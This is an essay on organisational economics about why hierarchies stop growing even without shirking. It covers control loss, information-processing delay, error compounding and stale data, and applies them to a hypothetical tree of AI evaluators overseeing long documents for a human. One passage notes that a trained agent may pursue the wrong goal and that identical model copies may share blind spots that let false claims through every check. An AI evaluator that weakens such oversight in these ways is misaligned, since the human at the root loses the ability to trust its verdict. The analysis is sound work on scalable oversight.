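# Limits to the size of hierarchies that do not come from loss of control

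## Control loss, perfect monitoring and the question they leave open

A hierarchy is an organisation shaped like a tree. Many people do the basic work at the bottom, each group of them answers to a supervisor, the supervisors answer to supervisors of their own, and one person sits at the top. Firms, armies and ministries take this shape, and economists have asked since at least the 1930s what stops firms from growing without end. The best-known answer is control loss, the shortfall between what the top wants and what the bottom does because people at each layer shirk or disobey. But a hierarchy could stop growing even if everyone in it worked hard and told the truth, because combining reports takes time, summaries drop information, experts are scarce, and work that people do separately has to fit together. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, call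 the study of such limits the less developed of two tracks in their field; the other deals with motivating people whose aims diverge. These limits matter more now that developers can build hierarchies out of AI systems, which may have no wish to shirk.

### Why one firm does not do everything

Ronald Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist when markets can coordinate production. He answered that using markets is costly, because buyers have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces that series of contracts with a single one, under which the employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits. By Coase's definition, a firm grows whenever the employer takes over another transaction that the market could have handled.

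This argument does not explain why firms stop growing. If direction saves money, one firm could keep taking over transactions until it ran the whole economy. Frank Knight, whom Coase quotes, wrote that the hope of monopoly profit also gives a firm a strong reason to try. Knight reasoned that some equally strong force must make firms less efficient as they grow, or competition could not survive.

Production technology does not obviously make a firm less efficient as it grows. A firm with one efficient factory can build a second to the same plan, staff it in the same way, and expect twice the output for twice the cost. Growth makes the firm less efficient only if the firm depends on something it cannot double. In a 1934 article, Nicholas Kaldor argued that this was coordination. Coordinating means weighing each decision against all the others, so he thought the decisions had to pass through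 one mind, and that a second factory with its own coordinator would be a separate firm. In the same year, Austin Robinson also attributed the limit on size to management. Coase similarly argued that a firm expands until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as using the market.

Kaldor's argument has a gap, though. A coordinator who runs short of time can appoint deputies, who can appoint deputies of their own, as happens in large firms. Whether coordination limits size then depends on how much each extra layer costs.

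### What each layer costs

Thirty years later, Oliver Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, quantified the control lost with each extra layer. In his model, every supervisor has *s* direct subordinates (the span), and each subordinate carries out a share *a*, between 0 and 1, of what the superior intended. The shares multiply because a subordinate can pass on only the part that reached him. With *L* layers of supervisors above the workers, a share $a^L$ of the top's intentions reaches the bottom. If *a* is 0.9, four layers leave $0.9^4$, or about 0.66.

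The size of the firm follows from this. There are $s^L$ workers, but their useful output is only $(as)^L$, while the wage bill, supervisors included, grows in step with $s^L$. Profit is then

$$(P - r)(as)^L - c\,s^L,$$

where *P* is the price of a unit of output, *r* is the cost of a unit apart from wages, and *c* is the wage cost per worker with a portion of the supervisors' pay added in. One more layer multiplies revenue by *as* and wages by *s*. Wages per unit of useful output therefore rise by a factor of 1/*a* with every layer, and at some depth the next layer no longer pays for itself. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best depth:

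$$a^L = \frac{c}{P-r}\cdot\frac{\ln s}{\ln(as)}.$$

The best depth depends heavily on *a*. Suppose the span is 8 and wages would take half of the margin *P* − *r* if nothing were lost between layers. The best depth is then about 6 layers when *a* is 0.9, about 13 when it is 0.95 and about 68 when it is 0.99. A firm with 6 layers would have about 260,000 workers, while one with 13 would need more workers than there are people on Earth. If *a* equals 1, there is no best depth and the firm should grow without limit. The argument that control loss limits firm size therefore depends on showing that *a* is well below 1.

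Data on firms do not settle the matter. Canbäck (2002), whose thesis tests Williamson's later and broader account of what limits firms, notes that economies of scale and a suitable divisional structure counteract those limits. Because these opposing influences tend to cancel, a simple comparison of size and performance among large firms does not show a strong relationship.

### Honest loss inside the same number

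Williamson defined *a* as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. He held that some loss would remain even if the objectives of the two were "perfectly consonant", so his "control loss" covers more than the shirking and disobedience that the term usually brings to mind.

Williamson gave two reasons that have nothing to do with motive. The first is that messages change as people relay them, even when nobody is cheating. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people copy a drawing of an owl in sequence, each working only from the previous copy, and after eighteen copies the owl had become a recognisable cat. Bartlett remarked that the participants in his relay experiments were often quite satisfied that they had passed on everything important. The second reason is that the chief executive has no spare time. When the firm adds a division, the chief executive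 can learn about it only by giving up some detail about the rest.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, simulate control loss without cheating. One boss gives orders to one worker, who follows them as he understands them and sends back the information he thinks she asked for. A little random garbling enters every message. In eight of ten runs of 100 periods, control held up for a while and then collapsed permanently at an unpredictable moment. The other two collapsed when run for longer. The result depends on the assumption that distortion gets disproportionately worse as the boss's requests drift from reality. In an earlier version, where the quality of the worker's answers was proportional to the quality of her questions, control went up and down but never collapsed. They defend the change with evidence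 from relay experiments like Bartlett's, but acknowledge that the model does not prove anything. The model also describes how one link decays over time and does not address the size of the firm.

### What better supervision can remove

Shirking is the easier part of *a* to deal with. *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (Calvo and Wellisz, 1978) showed that the limit on firm size depends on how supervision works. If employees know when a supervisor is checking on them, they can save their effort for those moments. Supervisors, who are checked in the same way, then supervise only part of the time, and the shortfalls multiply down the hierarchy much as in Williamson's formula. If employees cannot tell when they will be checked, slacking is always risky, and pay that they stand to lose can make steady effort the better choice at every layer. There are then no shortfalls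 to multiply, so the height of the hierarchy does not limit the firm's size.

Camacho and White (1981) contested the theorem in *A Note on Loss of Control*, which van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn regard as a mathematical refutation. But the general idea that good design can remove incentive losses does not depend on this one model. Mookherjee (2006), in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*, reviews a separate body of work in which subordinates hold private information about their costs and act in their own interest. In that work too, a superior who delegates can avoid any loss of control, provided that the parties are risk neutral, contracts run from the top down, and the superior can monitor payments or production assignments between subordinates. These conditions are demanding, but an organisation could aim for them.

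Some evidence from real organisations fits this picture. *Transmission control through organizational hierarchy* compares two ways of supervising, using 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments. Control by output, where the superior looks at results, passed through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss. Control by behaviour, where the superior watches how people work, showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. According to the study, this is because local conditions determine how closely managers watch behaviour. Output control helps most where results are easy to recognise, such as sales figures, and less where the output is a judgement, because a wrong judgement can look just like a right one.

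Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that organisations with effective monitoring can grow without limit and lose no efficiency, which would require monitoring to correct honest distortion too. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the argument because it requires a copy to be more faithful than its original. They have a point about pure relaying, since someone who sees only the eighteenth drawing in a chain of copies cannot work out that the first was an owl. A supervisor who goes back to the first drawing can correct the error, but this means redoing part of the subordinates' work and leaves less time for other tasks.

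### Perfect monitoring

Assuming perfect monitoring rules out shirking, so any limit on a hierarchy's size that remains must have another cause. Perfect monitoring means that every superior sees, without using any time or other resources, whether each subordinate worked and reported honestly. It gives nobody more time, memory or knowledge, so a superior may still be unable to tell whether an answer is correct. A subordinate can read a document carefully, reach the wrong conclusion and report it honestly, and the superior will see only that the subordinate was diligent and honest.

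The restriction on correctness matters because a superior who could see without effort whether every answer was right would not need subordinates to find the answers. In Williamson's terms, perfect monitoring raises *a* by eliminating shirking but leaves any garbling and overload in place. If a model with perfect monitoring still produces a limit on size, that limit does not come from loss of control in the narrow sense.

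Economists call an organisation whose members all want the same thing a team. As Garicano and Prat explain, Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory from the 1950s to study how such groups act when their members have different information. Giving one member more accurate information can never make a team worse off on average, since that member could always act as before. But the theory ignores the resources needed to collect and pass on information, and this need is what begins to make size a disadvantage.

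Suppose that communication, information processing and complicated contracts are all free, that agents do not collude, and that the person at the top can commit to rules in advance. Then, as Mookherjee sets out, a centre that collects everyone's information and sends back instructions can do at least as well as any arrangement that delegates decisions, so nobody would gain anything by building a hierarchy with layers. Real organisations have layers because no one at the centre can read everything. The costs that make layers necessary are therefore likely candidates for what limits their number, and perfect monitoring removes none of them. Garicano and Prat divide these costs into the running cost of processing and communicating information, the fixed cost of being able to communicate (learning a shared specialist language, for example), and the cost of knowledge.

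### A tree that checks 4,096 claims

AI developers meet the problem of size when a piece of work is too long or difficult for a person to judge. Someone who can tell whether a short answer from an AI system is good may be unable to judge a thousand pages of analysis. In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues proposed one response, recursive reward modelling. Developers train a reward model on human judgements to score an AI's output, then use the scores to train AI assistants on tasks that people can judge unaided. The assistants help people judge harder tasks, and developers use those judgements to train stronger assistants for still harder tasks.

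An evaluator tree applies assisted judgement within a single piece of work. AI evaluators check small parts of it and write reports, and other evaluators combine the reports level by level until one verdict reaches the root at the top, which is usually a human.

Suppose a technical document contains 4,096 claims and each evaluator can handle eight items. At the bottom, 512 evaluators check eight claims each. Above them, 64 evaluators read eight reports each, and 8 more do the same with the reports of those 64. The human at the root reads the last eight reports and decides whether to trust the document. This hierarchy has four layers and 585 evaluators, including the human.

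If each layer, including the one that reads the claims, delivered only 90% of what the layer above wanted, about 2,690 of the 4,096 claims would get the check the human intended. Perfect monitoring would eliminate the part of this shortfall that comes from skipped or faked checks. All 512 evaluators at the bottom would read their claims and report what they found, but some would still misjudge a claim in good faith. Each of the eight reports on the human's desk would still stand for 512 claims, and evaluators would have to wait for the layer below to write its reports before combining them.

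### Which quantity a limit holds down

Economists may mean several things when they say that an organisation cannot grow, and the tree helps to separate them. A limit on span alone does not cap the tree's size. If no node can handle more than eight reports, a fifth layer still raises the number of claims covered from 4,096 to 32,768. A limit on depth alone does not cap size either, if nodes can take on more reports. With a span of 64, two layers and 65 evaluators would cover the same 4,096 claims, and $a^L$ would rise from 0.66 to 0.81, provided that a node could read 64 reports as carefully as eight. That is a strong assumption, so span and depth have to trade off against each other. The tree has a maximum size only when both span and depth are limited. For example, a maximum span of 8 and a maximum depth of 4 allow at most 4,096 claims.

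A tree's throughput, the amount of work it finishes in a given time, is a separate issue. If the human needs an hour for the last eight reports, the tree can deliver at most one verdict an hour, however many evaluators work below the human.

Williamson's limit is a cost that rises with size, not a ceiling that no amount of money can lift. With *a* at 0.9 and a span of 8, each added layer multiplies useful output by 7.2 and wages by 8, so output keeps growing but wages grow faster. The firm stops adding layers when customers will not pay for the next one, so a higher price would justify a larger firm.

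The same arithmetic can limit the number of layers in the evaluator tree. Someone who buys furniture does not care how much effort the factory misdirected, but the human at the root needs a verdict on the whole document. If she requires at least 95 per cent of the checks to happen as she intended, then even with *a* at 0.99 she can have at most five layers, because $0.99^5$ is 0.951 and $0.99^6$ is 0.941. Hiring more evaluators at the bottom does not help. Having several evaluators check each item independently would raise *a* and let her add layers in exchange for more checking, but only if the evaluators do not all make the same mistake.

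### The claim that AI removes the obstacles

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey chapter for economists, suggest that the obstacles that keep human firms from growing without limit seem intrinsic to humans and not to AI. People can communicate only at a limited rate and know more than they can put into words, whereas artificial agents can transmit and process information almost instantly. Most people also dislike work, whereas developers can in principle design an AI agent's goals so that it does not shirk, which would make monitoring unnecessary. If this is right, Hadfield and Koh expect profound effects on the structure of industry. Their claim is about firms, but it carries over directly to a tree of evaluators.

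The argument about shirking is weaker than it looks, for a reason given in the same chapter. Developers cannot specify everything they want from an agent, just as employers cannot write complete contracts, so nobody can be sure what a trained agent is pursuing. A tireless agent might still work towards the wrong goal. If we assume perfect monitoring, we set this worry aside and accept Hadfield and Koh's second reason in full, so the case for unlimited size then depends only on communication.

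Speed solves only part of the problem here, because a message that arrives instantly can still be wrong or leave out what the reader needed. Hadfield and Koh themselves warn that copies of one agent may make correlated errors, which do not average out as the mistakes of different people might. If the 512 evaluators at the bottom of the tree are copies of a single model that cannot recognise a certain kind of false claim, that kind of claim will pass in every branch, even when the evaluators work honestly, with full effort and no delay.

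Williamson's assumption that losses only accumulate may be too pessimistic for evaluators. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong (2025) in which each agent along a chain of decisions may either correct an existing error or introduce a new one. For yes-or-no decisions where the right action is known and only its execution can go wrong, the agents with the highest ratio of corrections to new errors should go last. A layer that corrects more errors than it introduces is worth adding, so depth could improve a verdict. Hadfield and Koh think the final decision-makers are likely to be human at the current state of AI, though they don't consider this inevitable. As long as they are, one node in a tree of AI evaluators will still be limited by human reading speed and memory.

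## How long it takes to combine reports

Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to exchange messages almost instantly, but a message cannot affect a decision until its recipient has read it and combined it with the others. In the 1990s several economists built models of organisations that focus on the time this takes. Everyone in the models is honest and works willingly, but the organisation still needs time to reach a decision because each member can deal with only one item at a time.

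### Managers as processors

Radner's *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993) modeled managers as information processors with limited capacity. It studied the resources needed to handle information, which his earlier team theory had left out.

Suppose a firm wants to add up the orders from *N* sales offices. Cukrowski (1995), in *The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm*, describes what a manager can do in Radner's model. Each manager has an inbox of unlimited size and a running total, and can add one item from the inbox to the total in each period. Sending the total to a colleague takes no time, but the colleague takes one period to add it, the same as for a raw figure. The work ends when one manager has a total covering all *N* figures.

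Radner judged a network of managers by how many managers it uses and by the delay between the arrival of information and the decision based on it. A network is efficient if no other network has a shorter delay with the same number of managers, or the same delay with fewer.

Managers can share the adding because addition is associative, which means that (A + B) + C equals A + (B + C). Anyone can therefore combine any two partial totals without changing the answer. Finding a maximum is associative too, since the largest figure overall is the largest of the groups' largest figures. Votes can be combined in the same way if each group reports its counts. If each group reports only which side won, the result can depend on the grouping. For example, if three groups of three vote 2–1, 2–1 and 0–3, two of the three groups are in favour, although only four of the nine members voted yes.

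Many routine decisions consist mainly of associative steps. Cukrowski lists pattern matching, picking the best of several projects, and weighted sums, which firms use for forecasting. The evaluator tree fits the model if the human wants to know how many of the 4,096 claims are false, or which error is the most serious. The model does not cover judgements that do not combine in this way.

### The shortest possible delay

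One manager working alone needs *N* periods. If *P* managers share the work, and *P* is no larger than *N*, the shortest possible delay is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{P} \right\rfloor + \left\lceil \log_2\left(P + N \bmod P\right) \right\rceil.$$

The half-brackets on the left round down, those on the right round up, and *N* mod *P* is the remainder when *N* is divided by *P*.

The first term is the time during which every manager reads raw figures. At the end of it, there are *P* partial totals and *N* mod *P* unread figures. Each later addition combines two of these pieces into one, so the number of pieces can at best halve in each period. The second term is the number of halvings needed to reach a single piece. No arrangement can be faster, because a manager's first reading only fills an empty register and each later one removes a single piece, so at least *P* + *N* mod *P* pieces must remain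 when the first term ends.

The formula agrees with a small example from Garicano and Prat, in which one manager takes four periods to add four figures. Two managers take three periods, because they each read a pair of figures in the first two and the results are combined in the third. When *P* is a power of 2 that divides *N*, the formula becomes *N*/*P* + log₂ *P*. Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, give the same delay for the network that Radner proposed.

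Hiring more managers shortens the reading but lengthens the combining. With *N*/2 managers, each reads two figures and the total delay is 1 + log₂ *N*. Hiring more managers than this cannot shorten the delay, because each further round of combining can at most double the number of figures that a total covers. Van Zandt (1994), in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, gives the minimum as log₂ *N*, rounded up, for computers that share one memory and can read two numbers at once. Radner's managers need one period more because they read the first two figures separately. For 4,096 claims, the minimum in Radner's model is therefore 13 periods, which a firm reaches with 2,048 managers.

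### The same evaluators, 32 periods or 17

In the running example, each evaluator reads eight items, one per period, and each layer waits for the one below, so the four layers take 32 periods. The formula gives 17 periods for the same 585 evaluators. In the first seven periods, each evaluator reads seven of the 4,096 claims, which leaves 585 partial reports and one unread claim. The evaluators then combine these 586 pieces in pairs, which reduces them to 293, 147, 74, 37, 19, 10, 5, 3, 2 and finally 1 over ten more periods.

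The balanced tree loses the other 15 periods to waiting. Its 73 higher evaluators have nothing to read for the first eight periods, and the 512 at the bottom have nothing to do for the last 24. Radner's network keeps more of them busy by giving everyone, including the person at the top, an equal share of the raw claims. In Schulte and Grüner's description of how to build it, the managers are numbered and divide the claims as evenly as possible. When they finish reading, each even-numbered manager passes a result to the manager numbered one lower. The remaining managers take new numbers and repeat the procedure until one is left.

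The resulting organisation looks odd because the manager at the top receives one report from a colleague who has only read raw claims, another from someone who has combined two people's findings, and eventually one that covers up to half of all the work. According to Cukrowski, Radner noted that AT&T called this "skip-level reporting", but he did not think the practice was widespread.

Both arrangements require 4,680 readings, because somebody must read each of the 4,096 claims and 584 reports. Meagher and Van Zandt (1998) argue in *Managerial costs for one-shot decentralized information processing* that an organisation's spending should be measured by the time its managers are busy. On that measure, Radner's network saves 15 periods at no extra cost. An organisation that pays managers whether they are busy or idle could instead use the network to employ fewer of them, since 167 managers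 would match the balanced tree's 32 periods.

Changing the span of the balanced tree trades evaluators against time:

| Span | Layers | Evaluators | Delay of the balanced tree | Shortest delay with as many evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 4,095 | 24 | 13 |
| 4 | 6 | 1,365 | 24 | 14 |
| 8 | 4 | 585 | 32 | 17 |
| 16 | 3 | 273 | 48 | 24 |
| 64 | 2 | 65 | 128 | 70 |

A span of 4 gives the same delay as a span of 2 with a third of the evaluators. A span of 64 cuts the tree to two layers, which limits the losses in Williamson's formula. Compared with a span of 8, it needs a ninth of the evaluators but takes four times as long, because each node has to read 64 items one after another.

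### Why spans narrow towards the top

Radner's network is the fastest, but most organisations keep to regular layers. Michael Keren and David Levhari studied the speed of such hierarchies in 1979, before Radner. *Coordination and delay in hierarchies* (Patacconi 2009) sets out their model. A manager with *s* subordinates needs *as* + *b* periods to deal with them, where *a* is the time per subordinate and *b* is a fixed amount. Suppose the top manager has $s_1$ subordinates, each of whom supervises $s_2$ workers, and the total number of workers, $s_1 s_2$, is given. The firm then pays 1 + $s_1$ managers and waits *a*($s_1$ + $s_2$) + 2*b* periods.

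If only speed matters, the two spans should be equal, because equal spans have the smallest sum for a given product. If wages matter as well, the top span should be smaller, because widening it adds managers to the payroll and widening the lower span does not.

In the evaluator tree, spans of 4, 8, 8 and 16 from the top down let 293 evaluators cover the 4,096 claims in 36 periods. A span of 8 throughout takes 32 periods but needs 585 evaluators. Reversing the order, with 16 at the top and 4 at the bottom, also takes 36 periods but needs 1,169 evaluators. Keren and Levhari argued that armies have more even spans than firms because armies put saving planning time ahead of the cost of staff.

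In 1983 they turned to average cost. As Van Zandt describes it, the analyst chooses a price for delay, which rises with the size of the problem, and adds it to the wages. In a balanced tree the result depends almost entirely on that price. With a span of 8 there is about one evaluator for every seven claims, however many claims there are, so wages per claim hardly change with size. If each claim loses a little value for every period it waits, average cost rises with the logarithm of size. If waiting costs the organisation a fixed sum per period, large organisations spread that sum over more claims and their average cost falls. The model does not determine which case applies, and Van Zandt thinks it more accurate to derive the cost of delay from the decision the information is used for.

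In Patacconi's own model, managers can also spend time planning, which reduces how much their subordinates duplicate each other's work. He assumes no conflict of interest between the organisation and its members. In the cheapest hierarchy, senior managers spend more time coordinating than junior ones and have fewer direct subordinates, provided that coordination does not become much more valuable as the group grows. This is because an hour of planning at the top improves the work of the whole hierarchy and costs one manager's wage, while an hour from every junior manager costs many wages. When only speed matters and the best design is unique, these differences disappear, and managers in every layer should have the same number of direct subordinates.

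Patacconi (2005), in *Optimal Coordination in Hierarchies*, an earlier version of the work, also covers organisations in which reports travel back up. He finds a further reason for planning at the top in these organisations, because duplication that begins there spreads to everyone below, while a superior can discard duplicated material in a subordinate's report. This assumes that spotting the duplication takes no effort.

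Patacconi cites some evidence that fits this pattern. In data on American and Canadian oil refineries, the span shrinks from foreman to general foreman, and again from general foreman to superintendent. He also tries to explain why American firms have removed layers and widened the span at the top over the past two decades. In Keren and Levhari's model, urgency always makes a hierarchy taller and narrower, so the model does not easily explain why firms flatten as competition speeds up. Patacconi's model allows urgency to flatten the hierarchy if workers become much faster when they concentrate on narrow tasks. He offers this as a possible explanation, and other causes could produce the same trend.

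### A steady stream of work

Radner's 17 periods are the time for a single document. Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont asked in 1994 what happens when new batches of information keep arriving. How often an organisation can start a new batch then matters, and this depends on its busiest member. In their model, managers work faster when they repeat the same kind of task, but splitting the work among more specialists means that more people have to read one another's reports.

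Garicano and Prat illustrate the difference with four items. In Radner's arrangement, two managers finish in three periods, but the one who combines the results is busy for all three, so the pair can accept a new batch only every third period. In Bolton and Dewatripont's arrangement, two managers read two items each and a third reads their two reports. A batch takes four periods, but a new one can start every second period because no manager reads more than two items or reports per batch. The second arrangement is a regular pyramid, which may be one reason pyramids are more common than skip-level reporting.

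The evaluator tree shows the same contrast on a larger scale. Each verdict from the balanced tree takes 32 periods, but the tree can start a new document every eight because no evaluator reads more than eight items. Radner's network can start one only every 17 periods because its top manager is busy for all 17. This disadvantage comes from keeping people in fixed positions. Van Zandt reports that if managers can change places between problems, the efficient way to handle a stream of problems closely resembles the efficient way to handle a single one, and the network as a whole is no longer a hierarchy. Copies of an AI system can change places easily, but the human at the root cannot.

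### When processors make mistakes

Schulte and Grüner dropped Radner's assumption that managers never add wrongly. In their model, a group has to choose the best of *N* alternatives. A manager compares two at a time and mistakenly discards the better one with probability *q*. Schulte and Grüner compare Radner's network with two balanced trees, one in which every superior has exactly two subordinates and one in which everybody reports to a single boss. Radner's network is fast, and it is also the most likely of the three to pick the best alternative and the least likely to pick the worst, whatever the number of managers and alternatives, as long as managers are right more often than wrong.

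The best alternative reaches the top only if it wins every comparison along the way. A manager who works through a long pile puts the first items through many comparisons and the last through only one. Doubling the number of managers in Radner's network halves each pile and adds only one later comparison. The network therefore does best with *N*/2 managers, which is also the number that makes it fastest.

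Suppose the evaluators in the tree are looking for the most serious error among 4,096 claims, and in 1% of comparisons they drop the more serious of two errors. Schulte and Grüner's formulas imply that one evaluator alone would report the most serious error about 2% of the time. Radner's network would report it 69% of the time with 64 evaluators, 87% with 512 and 89% with 2,048. The same reasoning gives 84% for the balanced tree with a span of 8. Most of the gain comes from dividing the claims among evaluators, and the shape of the network matters less.

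These figures also lead to something like Williamson's multiplication. With 2,048 evaluators, success takes 12 correct comparisons in a row, so its chance is $0.99^{12}$, or about 89%, and each doubling of the number of claims multiplies it by 0.99 again. If evaluators are wrong in 5% of comparisons, the chance drops to 54%. So even though everybody is honest, mistakes compound as the tree grows, while delay only adds up.

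Schulte and Grüner acknowledge that they simplify by making managers as likely to confuse the best alternative with the worst as with the second best, which may be too harsh. Their calculation also treats mistakes as independent, which may be too kind for AI, because identical copies may make correlated mistakes. Cukrowski also found that the case for skip-level reporting is fragile once mistakes matter, though skip-level reporting remains efficient if all the processors have the same objective, as Schulte and Grüner's managers do. He concluded that, in general, the best structure has to be worked out separately for each decision problem.

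### What survives perfect monitoring

The delay formula doesn't include anyone's motives. Van Zandt and Radner (1999) explicitly leave incentives aside in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*. Even under perfect monitoring, a superior has to wait for subordinates to finish all eight reports and then read them. Perfect monitoring could save time only where people repeat each other's work to guard against shirking. The superior would then have fewer items to read, but the remaining ones would still have to be combined in rounds.

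The remaining delay grows very slowly if the number of evaluators grows with the workload. If the running example had eight times as many claims, 32,768, and a fifth layer raised the staff to 4,681 evaluators, the balanced tree would take 40 periods instead of 32. Radner's network would take 20 instead of 17. If the staff stayed at 585, the shortest possible delay would rise to 66 periods, because each evaluator would have to read 56 claims before any combining could start.

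Logarithmic growth in delay slows a hierarchy down but does not limit its size. A deadline does limit it, though at a very large size. With half as many evaluators as claims, Radner's network could cover 8,388,608 claims in 24 periods, and each extra period would double that number. A balanced tree with a span of 4 could cover only 4,096 in the same time, so a deadline would limit an organisation with regular layers at a much smaller size. Without a deadline, delay stops growth only if the losses from waiting come to outweigh the gains from size, as they may when the facts change while reports are on their way up. Even then, Van Zandt and Radner find that larger organisations do not necessarily do worse.

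### Which parts of the delay AI can shorten

Delay in hours is the number of periods multiplied by the length of a period. Faster inference, where a trained model produces its answers more quickly, shortens the period. Running more copies shortens the time spent on raw claims, until each evaluator has only two. With either change, a report on 512 claims still cannot start until the reports it combines are finished.

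Longer context, which lets a model take in more text at once, does not help in Radner's model because every item takes a full period to read. Keren and Levhari's version, with its separate fixed time *b*, suits language models better. A language model reads its input largely in parallel but writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so reading another report adds little time, while writing its own takes longer. Suppose that writing a report takes 8 units of time and reading an item takes 1. Among balanced trees for 4,096 claims, a span of 8 is fastest, at 64 units. If reading an item takes only 0.01 units, a span of 64 is fastest, at about 17 units, nearly all spent writing two reports one after the other. Longer context can therefore remove layers, if the model reads 64 reports as carefully as eight, but each remaining layer still adds the time to write a report.

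Dividing hardware among several evaluators can be faster than giving it all to one. Cukrowski considered the equivalent question for firms, whether to put all staff and equipment into one centre or divide them. In his model, splitting a centre in two shortens the delay whenever doubling a centre's resources would multiply its speed by less than 2*N*/(*N* + 2), where *N* is the number of items. For 4,096 items that factor is 1.999, so even slightly diminishing returns favour several evaluators. AI systems easily meet this condition, because each token depends on the ones before it, which limits how much extra hardware can speed up a single answer.

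The human at the root is the hardest part to speed up. Suppose she needs an hour for eight reports, while an AI evaluator needs one minute per item. At eight items per evaluator, the three AI layers take 24 minutes, so the verdict takes 84 minutes in total. Making the AI evaluators ten times faster cuts this to about 62 minutes, and it can't fall below 60 however fast they become.

Radner's network is a poor choice for an evaluator tree if a human simply takes the top position, because she would have to process 17 items in a row, which would take her more than two hours. Schulte and Grüner note that most later changes to Radner's model leave his network at least close to efficient, and that the exception is a 1997 model by Andrea Prat in which some managers work faster than others. According to Patacconi's summary, ability in Prat's model rises with rank under certain conditions on wages,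 whereas an evaluator tree with a human at the top has its slowest reader in the highest position.

A better arrangement keeps the skip-level reporting below her. If the 584 AI evaluators combine their findings in Radner's way until eight reports are left, they finish in 14 minutes, and the human reaches her verdict after 74. Giving her four reports would save another half hour, but each would then have to cover 1,024 claims. Her questions add to the delay. Van Zandt points out that passing allocations down a hierarchy has the same structure as combining information, but in reverse. A question about the whole document therefore has to travel down through the layers before the answers can come back up. Each round of questions must also wait for the human to read the previous answers, which faster evaluators cannot speed up.

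## Information that is out of date when it reaches the top

Radner's formula gives the length of a delay but not how much harm it does. If the facts change while reports travel up a hierarchy, the person at the top bases decisions on a situation that no longer exists. Otherwise, the delay only makes people wait. Friedrich Hayek raised this problem in 1940 as an objection to central planning, arguing that what matters in practice is how quickly an economy adjusts to daily changes.

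The managers in Radner's model do batch processing, summarising a fixed set of data once. In real-time processing, new data arrive and the organisation makes a new decision in every period. Van Zandt and Radner study a firm that processes data in real time. It has several sales offices, sets its output centrally, and loses money whenever output differs from total demand, so its managers have to keep forecasting total demand.

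### How quickly old data lose their value

Suppose that demand at each office fluctuates around an average, and that about 95% of any deviation remains one period later. If $X_t$ is the deviation in period *t*, then

$$X_t = \gamma X_{t-1} + W_t,$$

where γ is 0.95 and $W_t$ is a new random shock. With data that are *d* periods old, the best forecast is $\gamma^d$ times the old deviation. Variance, the usual measure of how much a quantity fluctuates, is an average of squares, so this forecast explains a share $\gamma^{2d}$ of today's variance. The data lose about 10% of their value in one period and half of it in about seven.

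If the evaluators in the running example track 4,096 such quantities instead of checking claims, a decision by 585 evaluators takes 17 periods in Radner's network and 32 in the balanced tree. Data that are 17 periods old explain $0.95^{34}$, or about 17%, of today's variance, and data that are 32 periods old explain about 4%. If the evaluators look up the latest figure whenever they reach a new item, instead of using figures recorded at the start, these shares rise to about 24% and 6%.

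Delay therefore harms a growing organisation more than one might expect from the logarithm in Radner's formula. With half as many evaluators as quantities, doubling the number of quantities adds only one period, but each added period multiplies the explained share by 0.9025. The share is about 26% for 4,096 quantities, 19% for 32,768 and 12% for a million. The loss compounds with size, as it does in Williamson's formula, even though nobody shirks or garbles a message.

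### When fresh data are worth more than a report

Up to a point, sharing the work always shortens the delay in batch processing, but in real-time processing it can make decisions worse. A manager who spends a period reading a subordinate's report cannot spend it reading new data, which would be more recent than anything in the report. In an earlier version of their paper, Van Zandt and Radner compare this to choosing between today's newspaper and a subordinate's summary of the previous five days' news.

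One example of the problem is a firm with four sales offices that starts a new forecast every period. The last column of the table shows the results of the formula above with γ = 0.95.

| How the firm makes each forecast | Age of the four figures, in periods | Managers needed | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One manager, figures from a single period | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 66% |
| Two managers, figures from a single period | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5 | 74% |
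| One manager, latest figures | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 78% |
| Two managers, latest figures | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 5 | 77% |

A second manager improves the forecast when all the figures come from a single period, but makes it slightly worse and adds to the payroll when managers use the latest figures. Adding a manager starts to help when there are more figures to read. With eight offices, forecasts by two managers using the latest figures explain about 70% of the variance, compared with 65% for one manager.

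If the environment changes fast enough, delegation never helps. Van Zandt and Radner prove that if the offices are independent, losses grow with the square of the error and γ is no more than $\sqrt{1/2}$ (about 0.71), one manager should compute each forecast alone. This holds for any number of offices, even if managers cost nothing. The reason lies in the last period before a decision. A manager who reads a new figure gets data that are one period old and worth $\gamma^2$. A subordinate who has been reading one figure per period can offer figures that are two, three, four and more periods old, which together are worth less than

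$$\gamma^4 + \gamma^6 + \gamma^8 + \dots = \frac{\gamma^4}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

When $\gamma^2$ is one half or less, this sum is no larger than $\gamma^2$, so the new figure is always the better choice. When γ is above the threshold, the best number of managers per forecast grows without limit as the firm grows.

### How size helps and hurts

The amount of recent data that a single decision can use is limited, no matter how many managers a firm hires. Van Zandt and Radner call this the "iron law of delay". In Radner's model, a decision can use one figure that is one period old, two figures that are no more than two periods old, four that are no more than three periods old, and so on. If a decision uses 4,096 figures, at least half of them must be 13 or more periods old. Using recent data about one office therefore limits how much recent data the decision can use about others, and this problem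 gets worse as the firm grows.

Two other effects favour large firms. A large firm pools risks, because high demand at one office partly offsets low demand at another. Its offices also share information and the cost of getting it. If one trend affects every office, forecasting it costs no more for a thousand offices than for ten.

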